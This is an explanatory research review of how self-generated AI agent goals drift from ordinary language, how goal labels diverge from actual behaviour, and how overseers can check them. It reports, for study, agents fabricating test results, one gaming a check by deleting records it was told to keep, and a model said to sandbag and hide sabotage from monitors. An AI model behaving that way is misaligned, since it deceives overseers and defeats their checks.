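People can approve, delete or rewrite an agent's goals only if they understand them. A language model starts out writing goals in ordinary English, but further training can change this. If training rewards a sentence only for what it gets another component to do, any string of words with the same effect earns the same reward, so the model can stop using words with their usual meanings. Researchers call this language drift.

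Suppose a goal generator and a policy train together in a kitchen and earn a reward whenever the policy slices an apple. At first, the generator writes "slice the apple." If it later happens to write "slice apple apple" and the policy still slices the apple, training reinforces the new wording just as much. After many such changes, the generator's goals may still guide the policy but be unreadable to people.

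Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift, which they call structural, semantic and pragmatic. These invented goals show what each might look like in a kitchen agent:

| What drifts | Goal sentence | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (structural) | "apple apple slice board" | Slices the apple on the board |
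| Word meaning (semantic) | "Polish the apple" | Slices the apple |
| Use (pragmatic) | "Take something out of the fridge" | Empties the fridge |

Readers can see that something is wrong with the first sentence. The second would mislead them, but watching the agent once would reveal the problem. Drift in use is the hardest to catch because the sentence is good English and literally true, as when an agent whose stated goal is to take something out of the fridge empties it.

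### English as a private code

The classic demonstration is a translation game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019). One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Each agent first learned from human translations, so the English was reasonable at the start. The researchers then trained the two together on image captions. They rewarded the first agent only for messages that made the correct German sentence more likely, and the reward did not measure the quality of the English.

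BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One English message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated the last word several times. From this message, the second agent still produced German about an older man in black. In one run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

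The drift contributed little to the agents' success. When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent, so that its English couldn't change, and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.4. Letting the English drift added only about two points.

Lazaridou and her co-authors had a speaker model describe one of two cartoon scenes to a listener model, which had to pick the right one. When the pair learned from scratch, rewarded only for success, the listener was right 98% of the time on difficult pairs of scenes. People who read the same messages were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. People may therefore be unable to understand messages that work between two models trained together.

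Lazaridou and colleagues isolated drift in use by having the speaker choose among captions that people had written, which guaranteed good grammar and literal truth. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the model listener still picked the right scene. With the agents' vision networks fixed, the model listener scored 88% and people scored 92%. When those networks could also adapt, the model listener's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

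The two models had evidently developed private conventions. But people's scores fell by only four points, and most of the gap between people and the model listener came from the model's improvement. Drift in how the models used language did far less damage here than the collapse of grammar did in other versions of the game.

### What holds the words in place

The most common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the model before reward training, $\pi$ the model during it, $m$ a message and $R$ the reward, training maximises

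$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}\left[\,R(m) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence. Suppose training raises the probability of writing "punk" at some point in a sentence from 0.001 to 0.9. The logarithm is then about 6.8, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the word costs 0.68 of reward. The agent will still drift if "punk" earns more than that.

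The penalty also does little to prevent drift in how an agent uses sentences. "Take something out of the fridge" was already a fairly likely sentence, so the agent incurs almost no penalty for giving it a private meaning.

In the picture game, a KL penalty raised people's accuracy from 62% to 69%. People had scored 78% with the same kind of captioning model before reward training, so the penalty recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

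Lee and colleagues tried a different approach to the translation game, rewarding English that a separate language model scored as likely. This restored much of the grammar but less of the meaning. The agent also began to add stray quotation marks, which are common in text used to train language models. They then added a reward for messages that matched the picture being described. Using both rewards produced the best English, and the researchers no longer found substitutions like "punk" for "child".

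This grounding in images requires a picture for every sentence. It might suit a robot whose goal is to put a cup on a shelf, but would be hard to apply to goals like "find out whether the recipe works" or "write a better plan".

Another remedy is to keep retraining the agent on human text while it learns the task. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, compared this with a method that needs no further human text. They copy the agent and train the copy on the task. The copy then translates some sentences, and the original briefly learns to imitate those translations. The next round starts from the improved original. Because the imitation is short, the original tends to pick up regular patterns in the copy's language and miss its oddities.

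The table gives BLEU scores for both translation studies. Those from Lu and colleagues were taken at the point in each run when the German was best.

| Study | Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| | Reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| | Reward and language model | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| | Reward, language model and images | 24.8 | 28.1 |
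| Lu and colleagues | Before joint training | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| | Reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| | Reward and human text | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| | Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

In both studies, the agents that kept better English also produced better German, so readability doesn't always come at the expense of performance. But putting too much weight on readability can reduce performance. When Lu and colleagues gave the human text five times as much weight, the English score rose to 30.8 but the German score fell to 24.6.

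Seeded iterated learning has to continue for as long as the agent is training. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through and kept training the agent on the reward, its English soon deteriorated. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), a follow-up by Lu, Singhal and colleagues, reports that training on human text can collapse at a late stage, while seeded iterated learning makes the model worse at predicting human text. It combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

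Average scores also hide failures on rare words. After seeded iterated learning, a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall came out as "a man that the datawall of the datad". Such failures matter a lot for open-ended agents because their newest goals are the most likely to need unusual words and are also the ones people most need to read.

All these remedies favour the language people already use. This could be awkward for an agent that discovers something with no name, because it would have to describe the discovery at length or stretch the meaning of a familiar word. A fixed vocabulary would limit what the agent can express even more, because it would rule out new words altogether.

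### When goals are likely to drift

The models in these experiments were far smaller than modern language models, which are trained on much more human text. The mechanism still applies to modern models, but whether it affects an agent's goals depends on how designers train the goal generator.

In LMA3 and Voyager, the generator is a frozen model whose weights don't change when the agent succeeds, so the reward can't train it to use English differently. But its prompt includes past goals and skill names, and the system keeps mainly those that passed an automatic check. This selects sentences by their effects, rather like the speaker that chose among human captions. If a skill called "prepare the potato" only involves picking it up, the generator may treat the potato as prepared and set further goals that depend on it. The caption experiment suggests that the sentences would stay grammatical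 while their use slowly drifted from ordinary English. People could fix this by renaming the skills.

Training a generator with rewards puts more direct pressure on the goals it sets. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that invents programming tasks, solves them, and improves at both through reinforcement learning. The model gets no reward for proposing a task that it always or never solves. For other tasks, the reward is $1 - \bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is its success rate as the solver, so a task that it solves once in eight attempts gets 0.875. The reward depends on difficulty and correct formatting, but not on whether a person could understand the task.

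Most of these tasks are short Python programs, which helps keep them readable. For example, the solver might have to predict a program's output, and the software that runs Python determines the right answer. The model can't make `+` mean subtraction, however long it trains. It could still give its variables misleading names, since the program would run the same way.

One type of task includes plain English. The proposer writes a message describing a program, and the solver must reconstruct the program from the message and a few examples of its inputs and outputs. Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on the message. This looks a lot like the translation game, since one model both writes and reads the messages. But the proposer gets the most reward when the solver usually fails, so its messages may be more likely to become vague than to become an efficient private code.

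Later systems train proposers in similar ways. *Search Self-play* (2025) filters questions to check that they are solvable and fit a known answer, while *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) keeps the proposer to a given topic. A badly worded question could still satisfy either restriction.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, come closest to measuring how proposed tasks change. They sampled 800 questions from different stages of training with the *Absolute Zero* method and found that the questions got harder. The model's choice of words also became more predictable, though less so when it proposed tasks than when it solved them. They did not test whether people could still understand the questions.

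A brief search found no study that measured language drift in the text of self-generated goals or tasks. Researchers could check for it with fairly little effort by saving tasks from the beginning and end of a training run, shuffling them, and asking people to explain what each one requires.

### What reasoning traces suggest about goals

The closest well-studied case to self-generated goals is the chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Developers often reward a model for a correct final answer but not for any particular wording in its reasoning. Automated monitors can then check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

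*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why people can usually follow this text. On hard problems, a standard language model has to write down intermediate steps because it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word. Its early training on human text also gives it a strong habit of using words as people do. Korbak and colleagues warn that much more training on outcomes could weaken this habit, citing the picture-game study as evidence.

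Evidence about reasoning traces applies in part to goals, because a trained goal generator also starts out writing as people do, and its reward may not depend on its wording either. If reasoning traces stay in readable English after a lot of reinforcement learning, goals probably can too.

A reasoning trace can leave out part of the reasoning and still end in the right answer, but when a separate policy receives only a goal label, the label has to contain all the information the policy needs. Goals lose this advantage over reasoning traces when one model both sets and pursues the goal, because the model can then act on intentions it never wrote down. Goal labels are also much shorter than reasoning traces, so readers have less context for noticing that a word's meaning has changed.

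Recent evidence about reasoning traces mostly concerns what models leave out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's description of the decrease as "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes hid sabotage.

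OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. The card defines the decrease, in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, in terms of how much the reasoning reveals about the model's misbehaviour. These findings are weak evidence that goals will drift, because they don't show that Astra's English is becoming unreadable. They do show that text can stay readable while revealing less. For goals, this raises the separate question of whether a readable label accurately describes what the agent does.

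A change of architecture could remove written reasoning altogether. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. The experts worried that other companies would take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning without writing it down, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

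Designers of autotelic agents face a similar choice. An agent that represented its goals as lists of numbers might work well, but people couldn't read them.

### Clear goals that people still can't judge

Tests with readers can show whether people understand a goal. Lazaridou and colleagues ran such a test with people as the listeners, and needed 400 human judgements for each version of the speaker. Using language models as readers is much cheaper. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) prompts a language model to score how legible a reasoning trace is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. Developers could adapt the prompt for goals.

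A model reader might score well on text that people can't understand, so developers would still need to check some of its scores against human ones. They should also avoid using a reader that was trained alongside the generator. In the picture game, a listener model trained on human captions and then kept fixed predicted human accuracy well, but the listener trained with the speaker did not.

A person may understand every word of a goal and still be unable to judge whether it is sensible. "Find an input that makes this program return 17" is a clear instruction, but working out what an agent would learn from it takes some effort, and more if the program is long. *Absolute Zero* rewards its proposer for tasks that the solver usually fails, so the tasks should get harder as the solver improves, and Chae and colleagues observed that they did. A person who could easily judge the early tasks may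 be unable to judge the later ones, even if the language they are written in doesn't change.

There may also be too many goals for people to read. At each training step, the system in *Absolute Zero* proposes up to 192 tasks, 64 of each of its three types. The larger models were still improving after 200 steps, by which time they could have proposed 38,400 tasks. Even at 20 seconds each, which is little time to understand a program, reading them all would take more than 200 hours.

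People could read a random sample instead. If 1% of the tasks are objectionable, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one task in 10,000 is objectionable, the chance drops to about 3%. Sampling can therefore help people notice that an agent's goals are generally going wrong, but it will probably miss a single dangerous goal.

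## Whether goal labels match what the agent pursues

A readable goal helps a supervisor only if the agent pursues it. An agent could list "put the knife in the drawer" among its skills even if it only carries the knife to the drawer, or throws out everything else in the drawer before putting the knife away. In both cases the label is plain English and its words have their usual meanings.

Goal labels can fail to match an agent's behaviour in several ways. The relabeler can generate a description of something that never happened, and the reward function can score a failed attempt as a success. Even with perfect feedback, the policy can learn to pursue something that only coincided with the goal during training. A label can also omit side effects, or a meta-objective that shapes the agent's behaviour whatever its goal.

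### False successes

Language models can write convincing accounts of events that never took place. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own program. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and when its context grew very long, the model sometimes made up a tool's output instead of using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, though it had not run any. A relabeler using that log could easily record "make the tests pass" as an achieved goal.

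In LMA3, the kitchen agent, the reward function recognised 91% of true successes and wrongly accepted 9% of failures. Those figures sound reassuring, but whether to believe a reported success also depends on how often the agent really succeeds. If $p$ is the share of attempts that truly succeed, $s$ the share of successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts, then

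$$P(\text{real success} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at hard goals and 5% succeed. The judge accepts about 46 of the 50 successes and about 86 of the 950 failures, so only about 35% of the attempts it accepts are real successes. If half the attempts succeed and the judge's error rates stay the same, 91% of the attempts it accepts are real successes.

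*Guardian* (2025) presents a vision-language model that detects robot failures. In its developers' tests, the model recognised 91% of successful executions, the same share as LMA3's judge, but it accepted many more of the failed ones (24%). The table applies both judges' error rates to different rates of true success.

| Attempts that truly succeed | Reported successes that are real, at LMA3's error rates | At *Guardian*'s error rates |
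|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 4% |
| 5% | 35% | 17% |
| 20% | 72% | 49% |
| 50% | 91% | 79% |

Agents that mostly repeat easy skills belong near the bottom of the table, below those that keep attempting new and difficult goals, as open-ended agents should. The relabeler's descriptions are probably more accurate labels than goals set in advance, because the relabeler writes them after seeing what happened.

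Repeated attempts make it more likely that the judge will mistake a failure for a success. If an agent tries an impossible goal 20 times, and the judge has an independent 9% chance of accepting each failure, the judge has an 85% chance of accepting at least one.

When LMA3 accepts a failed attempt as a success, it stores the attempt as a skill that later goals can use as a subgoal. If a new goal has four subgoals and each stored skill has an independent 91% chance of matching its label, all four match 69% of the time. At 35% each, this falls to under 2%. Later successes may not correct the error, because LMA3 keeps only the shortest accepted sequence.

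When a judge wrongly labels failures as successes, training a neural network policy on them teaches it to produce more such failures. The policy's reported success rate can then rise while its real success rate stays flat. Developers won't notice if they measure progress with the same judge.

### How accurate success judges are

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on records of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Five judges built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest, and *Guardian*'s model scored 0.63.

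The results depended mostly on what a judge had to see. Judges did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on parts making contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success, and more reasoning didn't prevent this. Cropping the image to the relevant part raised the best judge's score by about two points. A supervisor should therefore trust a judge's approval of "move the cup to the shelf" more than the same judge's approval of "plug in the cable".

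*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports much better figures for a judge trained on about 52,600 robot episodes. The judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new episodes from a familiar model of robot. Chen also measured how reliably it ranked successes above failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 on the familiar robot and 0.890 on episodes from unfamiliar labs and robots. The model it started from had scored 0.900 on the latter, so the extra training evidently didn't help in unfamiliar settings, which an agent that seeks out novelty will keep producing.

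Robots' own reports of success can be even less reliable. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated episodes that the robot had flagged as successes, 500 for each of two tasks. The flag was false in 48% of the episodes where the task was to transfer an object and 32% of those where it was to insert one. The simulations varied the friction and the objects' positions, so these rates may not match those of real robots.

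*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language-model judges with experts on 1,302 attempts by web agents at tasks such as shopping and updating schedules. The experts agreed with 69.8% of the successes reported by the most precise judge, which used GPT-4o. Newer models may well do better, but the tasks all came from existing benchmarks, and goals that an agent invents for itself may be vaguer and harder to judge.

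### Learning the wrong goal from correct feedback

Even with a perfect judge, an agent's goal labels might not match what it pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn to pursue the wrong goal despite receiving correct rewards during training. In goal misgeneralization, an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little of the intended reward $R$, because it appears to be maximising some other reward $R'$. If someone moved the apple in LMA3's kitchen, the stored commands for slicing it might fail, but that wouldn't be goal misgeneralization, because the agent wouldn't be competently pursuing anything else.

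In CoinRun, a platform game, researchers rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Before the move, a supervisor could have watched hundreds of successful runs labelled "get the coin" without seeing anything wrong.

Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key made sense. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It had come to pursue a useful step for its own sake, which is worrying for agents that build goals out of subgoals.

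An agent can also cause the change in conditions that reveals it has learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) put an agent in a small simulated forest and rewarded it for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase, as many open-ended agents do. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and it took a long time to learn to chop sustainably. In a version where an empty forest could not regrow, it cut down every tree. Until the agent became skilled, the label "harvest wood sustainably" would have looked accurate.

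Language models can make similar mistakes without any reward training. Shah and colleagues showed a model ten examples of simple sums, each with two unknown values that it had to ask about. When they gave it "6 + 2", it replied, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask a question before answering. A relabeler or goal generator that learns from a few examples in its prompt could learn an unintended pattern in the same way.

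Greater capability may not fix a mismatch between an agent's goal labels and what it pursues. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a biased estimate of reward. Improving the world model would make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent can both have a faulty objective and misgeneralize it. Autotelic agents that rely on language-model judges are exposed to both problems.

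### What a label leaves out

A goal label usually names a result, and an agent can achieve that result while also doing many other things. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user asked for one. They had their judges flag unnecessary actions that might have side effects. Flags from a judge running on GPT-4o mini were correct only about 7% of the time. The judge caught between 32% and 76% of the cases that experts had found, depending on what information about the web page it received.

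A meta-objective can change behaviour without changing the label at all. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A language model compared pairs of messages from the game and picked the more promising one, and the researchers trained a reward function on its choices. They then combined this reward with the game's own:

$$r(o) = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}}(o) + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{task}}(o)$$

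Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $r_{\text{int}}$ is the reward based on the language model's preferences, $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, and the two $\alpha$ values are their weights. Agents trained on the language-model reward alone played sensibly. They explored, fought more monsters and survived longer than agents trained on the game's score.

In the hardest task, the agent also received 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. It succeeded about 30% of the time, yet it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a particular monster, kill it and eat the corpse, which made it hallucinate. It then avoided fighting until another creature looked like the oracle, which the game counted as success.

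Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward seemed harmless by itself. The agent with only the task reward did not pursue the goal any more faithfully, since it made no progress at all. The game's success check was flawed, and the language-model reward gave the agent the survival skills to exploit the flaw. When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt but kept its meaning much the same, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the oracle, though its label would have been the same as the exploiting agent's, "Find the oracle".

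An agent that can edit its own code may be able to interfere with the check directly. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which can produce a modified version of itself. In its main experiment, this raised the score on a set of programming tasks from 20% to 50%. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop inventing tool output, the behavior described earlier, and scored each version from 0 to 2.

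One version of the agent scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 without solving it, by removing records that the check relied on, even though it had been told to leave them alone. Selecting by score alone would have kept the second version. Agents gamed the check more often when they could see its code. The archive does preserve each version's changes, so people can trace how it got its score.

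### Checks and their blind spots

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an attempt counts as a success only when two judges accept it, and the judges have LMA3's error rates and make errors independently. When 5% of attempts truly succeed, the share of reported successes that are real rises from 35% with one judge to 84% with two, although the pair rejects 17% of the true successes. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the share stays at 35%. Navasardyan and colleagues found that all 13 of their judges did badly on contact, so the judges' errors on contact probably overlap a lot. A force sensor might add more than another model judging the same video.

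Tests written in code are often stricter than language-model judges. In the study of web agents by Lù and colleagues, 83.8% of the successes reported by hand-written rules were real, a higher share than for any of the language models. But the rules accepted only 55.9% of true successes, partly because agents can find valid solutions that the rules don't cover. Rejecting a success does less damage to the labels than accepting a failure, because it wastes an attempt but puts nothing false into memory. However, someone has to write a test for each goal, and the agents in NetHack and the *Darwin Gödel Machine* both exploited checks written in code.

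To detect goal misgeneralization, people need situations in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues treat this as a problem of inferring a goal from behaviour $\tau$. For two candidate goals, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid \tau)}{P(R' \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid R)}{P(\tau \mid R')} \cdot \frac{P(R)}{P(R')}$$

If the coin is always on the right, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same run. The first ratio on the right-hand side is then 1, and watching more of these runs doesn't help the observer distinguish the two goals. A single run on a level with the coin on the left can be almost enough to show which one the agent pursues.

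When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes giving such rare levels more weight by training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In simple grid worlds, this worked better than choosing levels at random, but it didn't always succeed.

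It is hard to think of the right variation for testing a goal label. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its behaviour in training could not have shown whether it was following colour or shape, because the target was always a yellow line. Such features are easy to separate in a simulated maze but much harder to separate for an agent that works on the open internet.

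People can catch false successes, and estimate what share of reported successes are real, by checking a random sample of those a judge reports. They don't need to know the judge's error rates or how often the agent succeeds. If 35% of the reported successes are real, a sample of 50 will usually give an estimate within about 13 percentage points of that figure. It makes sense to sample new goals separately from familiar ones, because more of the successes reported for new goals are likely to be false.

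Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert review some of the attempts, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them, even though they could inspect the websites when the screenshots were unclear. Spot checks are also nearly useless for detecting goal misgeneralization if reviewers see only ordinary conditions, since the CoinRun agent did get the coin in its training levels.

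Another option is to use a probe, a small model that learns to read information from a neural network's internal activity, on the policy. Navasardyan and colleagues note that existing probes for predicting robot failure lose accuracy with clutter, new lighting or reworded instructions. These probes also predict failure rather than identify what the policy is pursuing.

The CoinRun agent shows how a probe for goals could go wrong. It had a policy, which chose its actions, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them. Anyone who had read the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that its goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far.

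## Fixed goal grammars compared with free goal generation

Designers can avoid some of these mismatches by limiting the goals an agent can express. A goal grammar is a fixed set of rules that defines every available goal. Because the goals are simple and known in advance, engineers can usually write code that checks for success. A language model can instead propose any goal that fits in a sentence. This gives the agent far more to explore but makes it harder for an overseer to check the agent's goals before it acts.

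### A kitchen robot with 300 goals

Suppose every goal a kitchen robot can set names a verb, an object and a place, as in "wash the knife in the sink". With six verbs, ten objects and five places, the robot has 6 × 10 × 5 = 300 goals. A person who spends 20 seconds on each can review them all and delete the bad ones in under two hours. Rules make this quicker. Forbidding the robot to heat bleach removes five goals, one for each place, and taking bleach out of the vocabulary removes 30.

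The list becomes far too long to read if the robot can join goals with "and":

| Parts in the goal | Number of goals | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 1.7 hours |
| Two | 44,850 | 249 hours |
| Three | 4,455,100 | About 12 years of full-time work |

A computer could still check all 4.5 million goals against a rule quickly, but someone has to think of the rule. Pouring bleach or vinegar into the sink is an ordinary cleaning job, but together they give off toxic chlorine gas. Only five of the two-part goals involve pouring both into the same place, so a reviewer who read a sample would probably miss them. The same pairs appear in 1,490 of the three-part goals.

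Banning "and" doesn't solve this, because the robot could finish pouring the bleach and then choose pouring the vinegar as its next goal. Grammars are weakest here, because a person can approve every goal on the list without approving every sequence of them, and a checker that looks at one goal at a time won't account for the bleach already in the sink.

### Three grammars that researchers have used

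*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes DECSTR, a simulated robot arm trained to arrange three blocks. DECSTR has the smallest grammar. Each goal is a list of nine yes-or-no facts: whether each pair of blocks is close together, and whether each block is above each of the others. Only 35 of the 512 combinations are physically possible. The agent chooses its goals from arrangements it has already produced, and code rewards it when the blocks match the goal.

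A person could read all 35 goals in about 12 minutes. The agent learned to reach all of them and then had nothing new to try. The grammar grows quickly with more blocks. Five blocks would need 30 facts, which have about a billion combinations, though most would be physically impossible.

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that makes new goals out of sentences it has heard. In its two-dimensional world, it can go to places, grasp objects, and grow animals and plants by bringing them supplies. A grammar defines 256 achievable goals. A simulated parent describes what the agent has just done but never mentions 64 of these goals, which the researchers kept for testing.

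IMAGINE treats two words as interchangeable if it has received two sentences that differ only in those words. After receiving "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". The method produced 136 new sentences, including 56 of the 64 test goals, but also impossible goals such as "grow red lamp" and nonsense such as "go bottom top". Practising imagined goals raised the agent's success rate on the test goals from 51% to 76%.

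IMAGINE set itself many of the goals withheld from its lessons. The parent program never told it that plants could grow, yet it set itself the goal of growing them. Leaving a goal out of an agent's lessons is therefore a poor way to forbid it. Withholding a word works better, but the agent may still act on the thing the word names. IMAGINE never heard the word "flower" and so never used it in a goal, but it could still pick up a red flower while pursuing "grasp any red thing".

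A version of IMAGINE that imagined only achievable goals did about as well on the test as the original, while a version that imagined more nonsensical goals did no better than an agent that imagined none. The version limited to achievable goals did lose one kind of exploration, because it had less reason to try feeding furniture.

XLand, a 3D world from DeepMind, has a much larger grammar. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built its goals from about 200 simple statements about which things are near, on, seeing or holding each other. A goal might look like this:

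$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)$$

Each $\phi$ is a statement that is either true or false, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". This goal could reward a player for holding a purple sphere near a yellow one, or for being near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. With up to three alternatives of three statements each, XLand has more than $10^{18}$ goals. The training process chose the goals, not the agent, but an autotelic agent could use the same grammar.

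Nobody could read that list, but a person can understand any single goal on it, and software can work out exactly which situations the goal rewards. This is useful because goals with different wording can mean the same thing. "See the purple sphere or don't see it" rewards every situation, and so does "hold the yellow cube or don't hold it", so a ban on one wording would miss the other. Stooke and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two goals by what they reward:

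$$d(g_1, g_2) = \frac{\text{situations that only one of the goals rewards}}{\text{all possible situations}}$$

Here a situation is a combination of true and false statements. If the distance is 0, the two goals are the same. Two goals of this size mention at most 18 statements between them, which gives 262,144 situations, so a computer can easily compare the goals. Stooke and colleagues used the distance to keep the games they used for tuning well away from their test games. An overseer could use it to forbid every goal close to a banned one, but it measures logical similarity, not harm, and changing one statement might make a harmless goal dangerous.

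### What free generation adds and loses

The 300-goal robot cannot express sensible goals such as "use up whatever will spoil first" or "make the kitchen safe for a toddler", because someone would have had to foresee the idea of spoiling or of a toddler's reach. A language model can supply such ideas when they become relevant. Colas and colleagues describe the set of goals available to LMA3, the agent in the text kitchen, as "virtually unbounded". Language also makes it easy to build complicated goals from simple ones. *HERAKLES* (2025) uses this property to break an agent's goals into subgoals that it can practise.

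When an agent generates goals freely, an overseer can still read each goal before the agent pursues it. Nachkov and colleagues' agent, for example, writes its goal after seeing the user's message but before starting any task, so a reviewer could step in at that point. But nobody can list all the possible goals in advance. If people forbid a robot to heat bleach, a free generator might propose "warm up the cleaning liquid", so the ban has to rely on a classifier that judges meaning and sometimes gets it wrong.

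*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model that writes an agent's next goal as text, and notes that designers often restrict such goals to valid instructions that the agent can carry out.

Free language can also hide vagueness. A person who approves "make the kitchen safe for a toddler" may picture the robot putting the knives in a high cupboard, while the robot throws them away. In DECSTR's world of three blocks, even a plain instruction such as "get red above green" was compatible with an average of 16.7 final arrangements. Someone who approved the instruction would be approving all of them, including many they had probably not pictured.

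### Forms in between

Designers can combine some of a grammar's precision with some of the range of language. These invented examples show how a kitchen robot's goal might look in each form:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal grammar | "Put the bleach in the cupboard" |
| Typed template | "Put [hazard] in [high storage]", which a model fills with "the bleach" and "the top cupboard" |
| Reward-producing program | One point if the bleach goes into the cupboard and then stays there until evening |
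| Task written as code | A simulated kitchen, with a function that gives a reward when nothing dangerous is within a toddler's reach |
| Compiled proposal | "Make the kitchen safe for a toddler", which software translates into "put the bleach in the cupboard and put the knife in the cupboard" |
| Free language | "Make the kitchen safe for a toddler" |

A typed template is a sentence with gaps that accept only certain kinds of word. In the 300-goal kitchen, 50 goals involve slicing. If the types allow the robot to slice only apples and potatoes, and only on the counter, two of those 50 goals remain. A language model can choose the template and fill the gaps to suit the situation, so the robot benefits from the model's judgement of what is useful.

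Before the robot acts, software can check that every gap contains an allowed word, but not that people put each object in the right category or that the goal makes sense today. The robot also can't explore anything for which nobody wrote a template. A flexible template such as "find out whether [anything]" would allow more exploration, but because its gap accepts any text, it would also allow most of the goals that the types exclude.

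Programs can express goals that unfold over time. XLand's goals describe a single moment, so they cannot require one thing to happen before another. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom, then translated 98 of them by hand into a small programming language with terms for order, such as "then" and "until". In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. That goal specifies a result and restricts how the player can achieve it.

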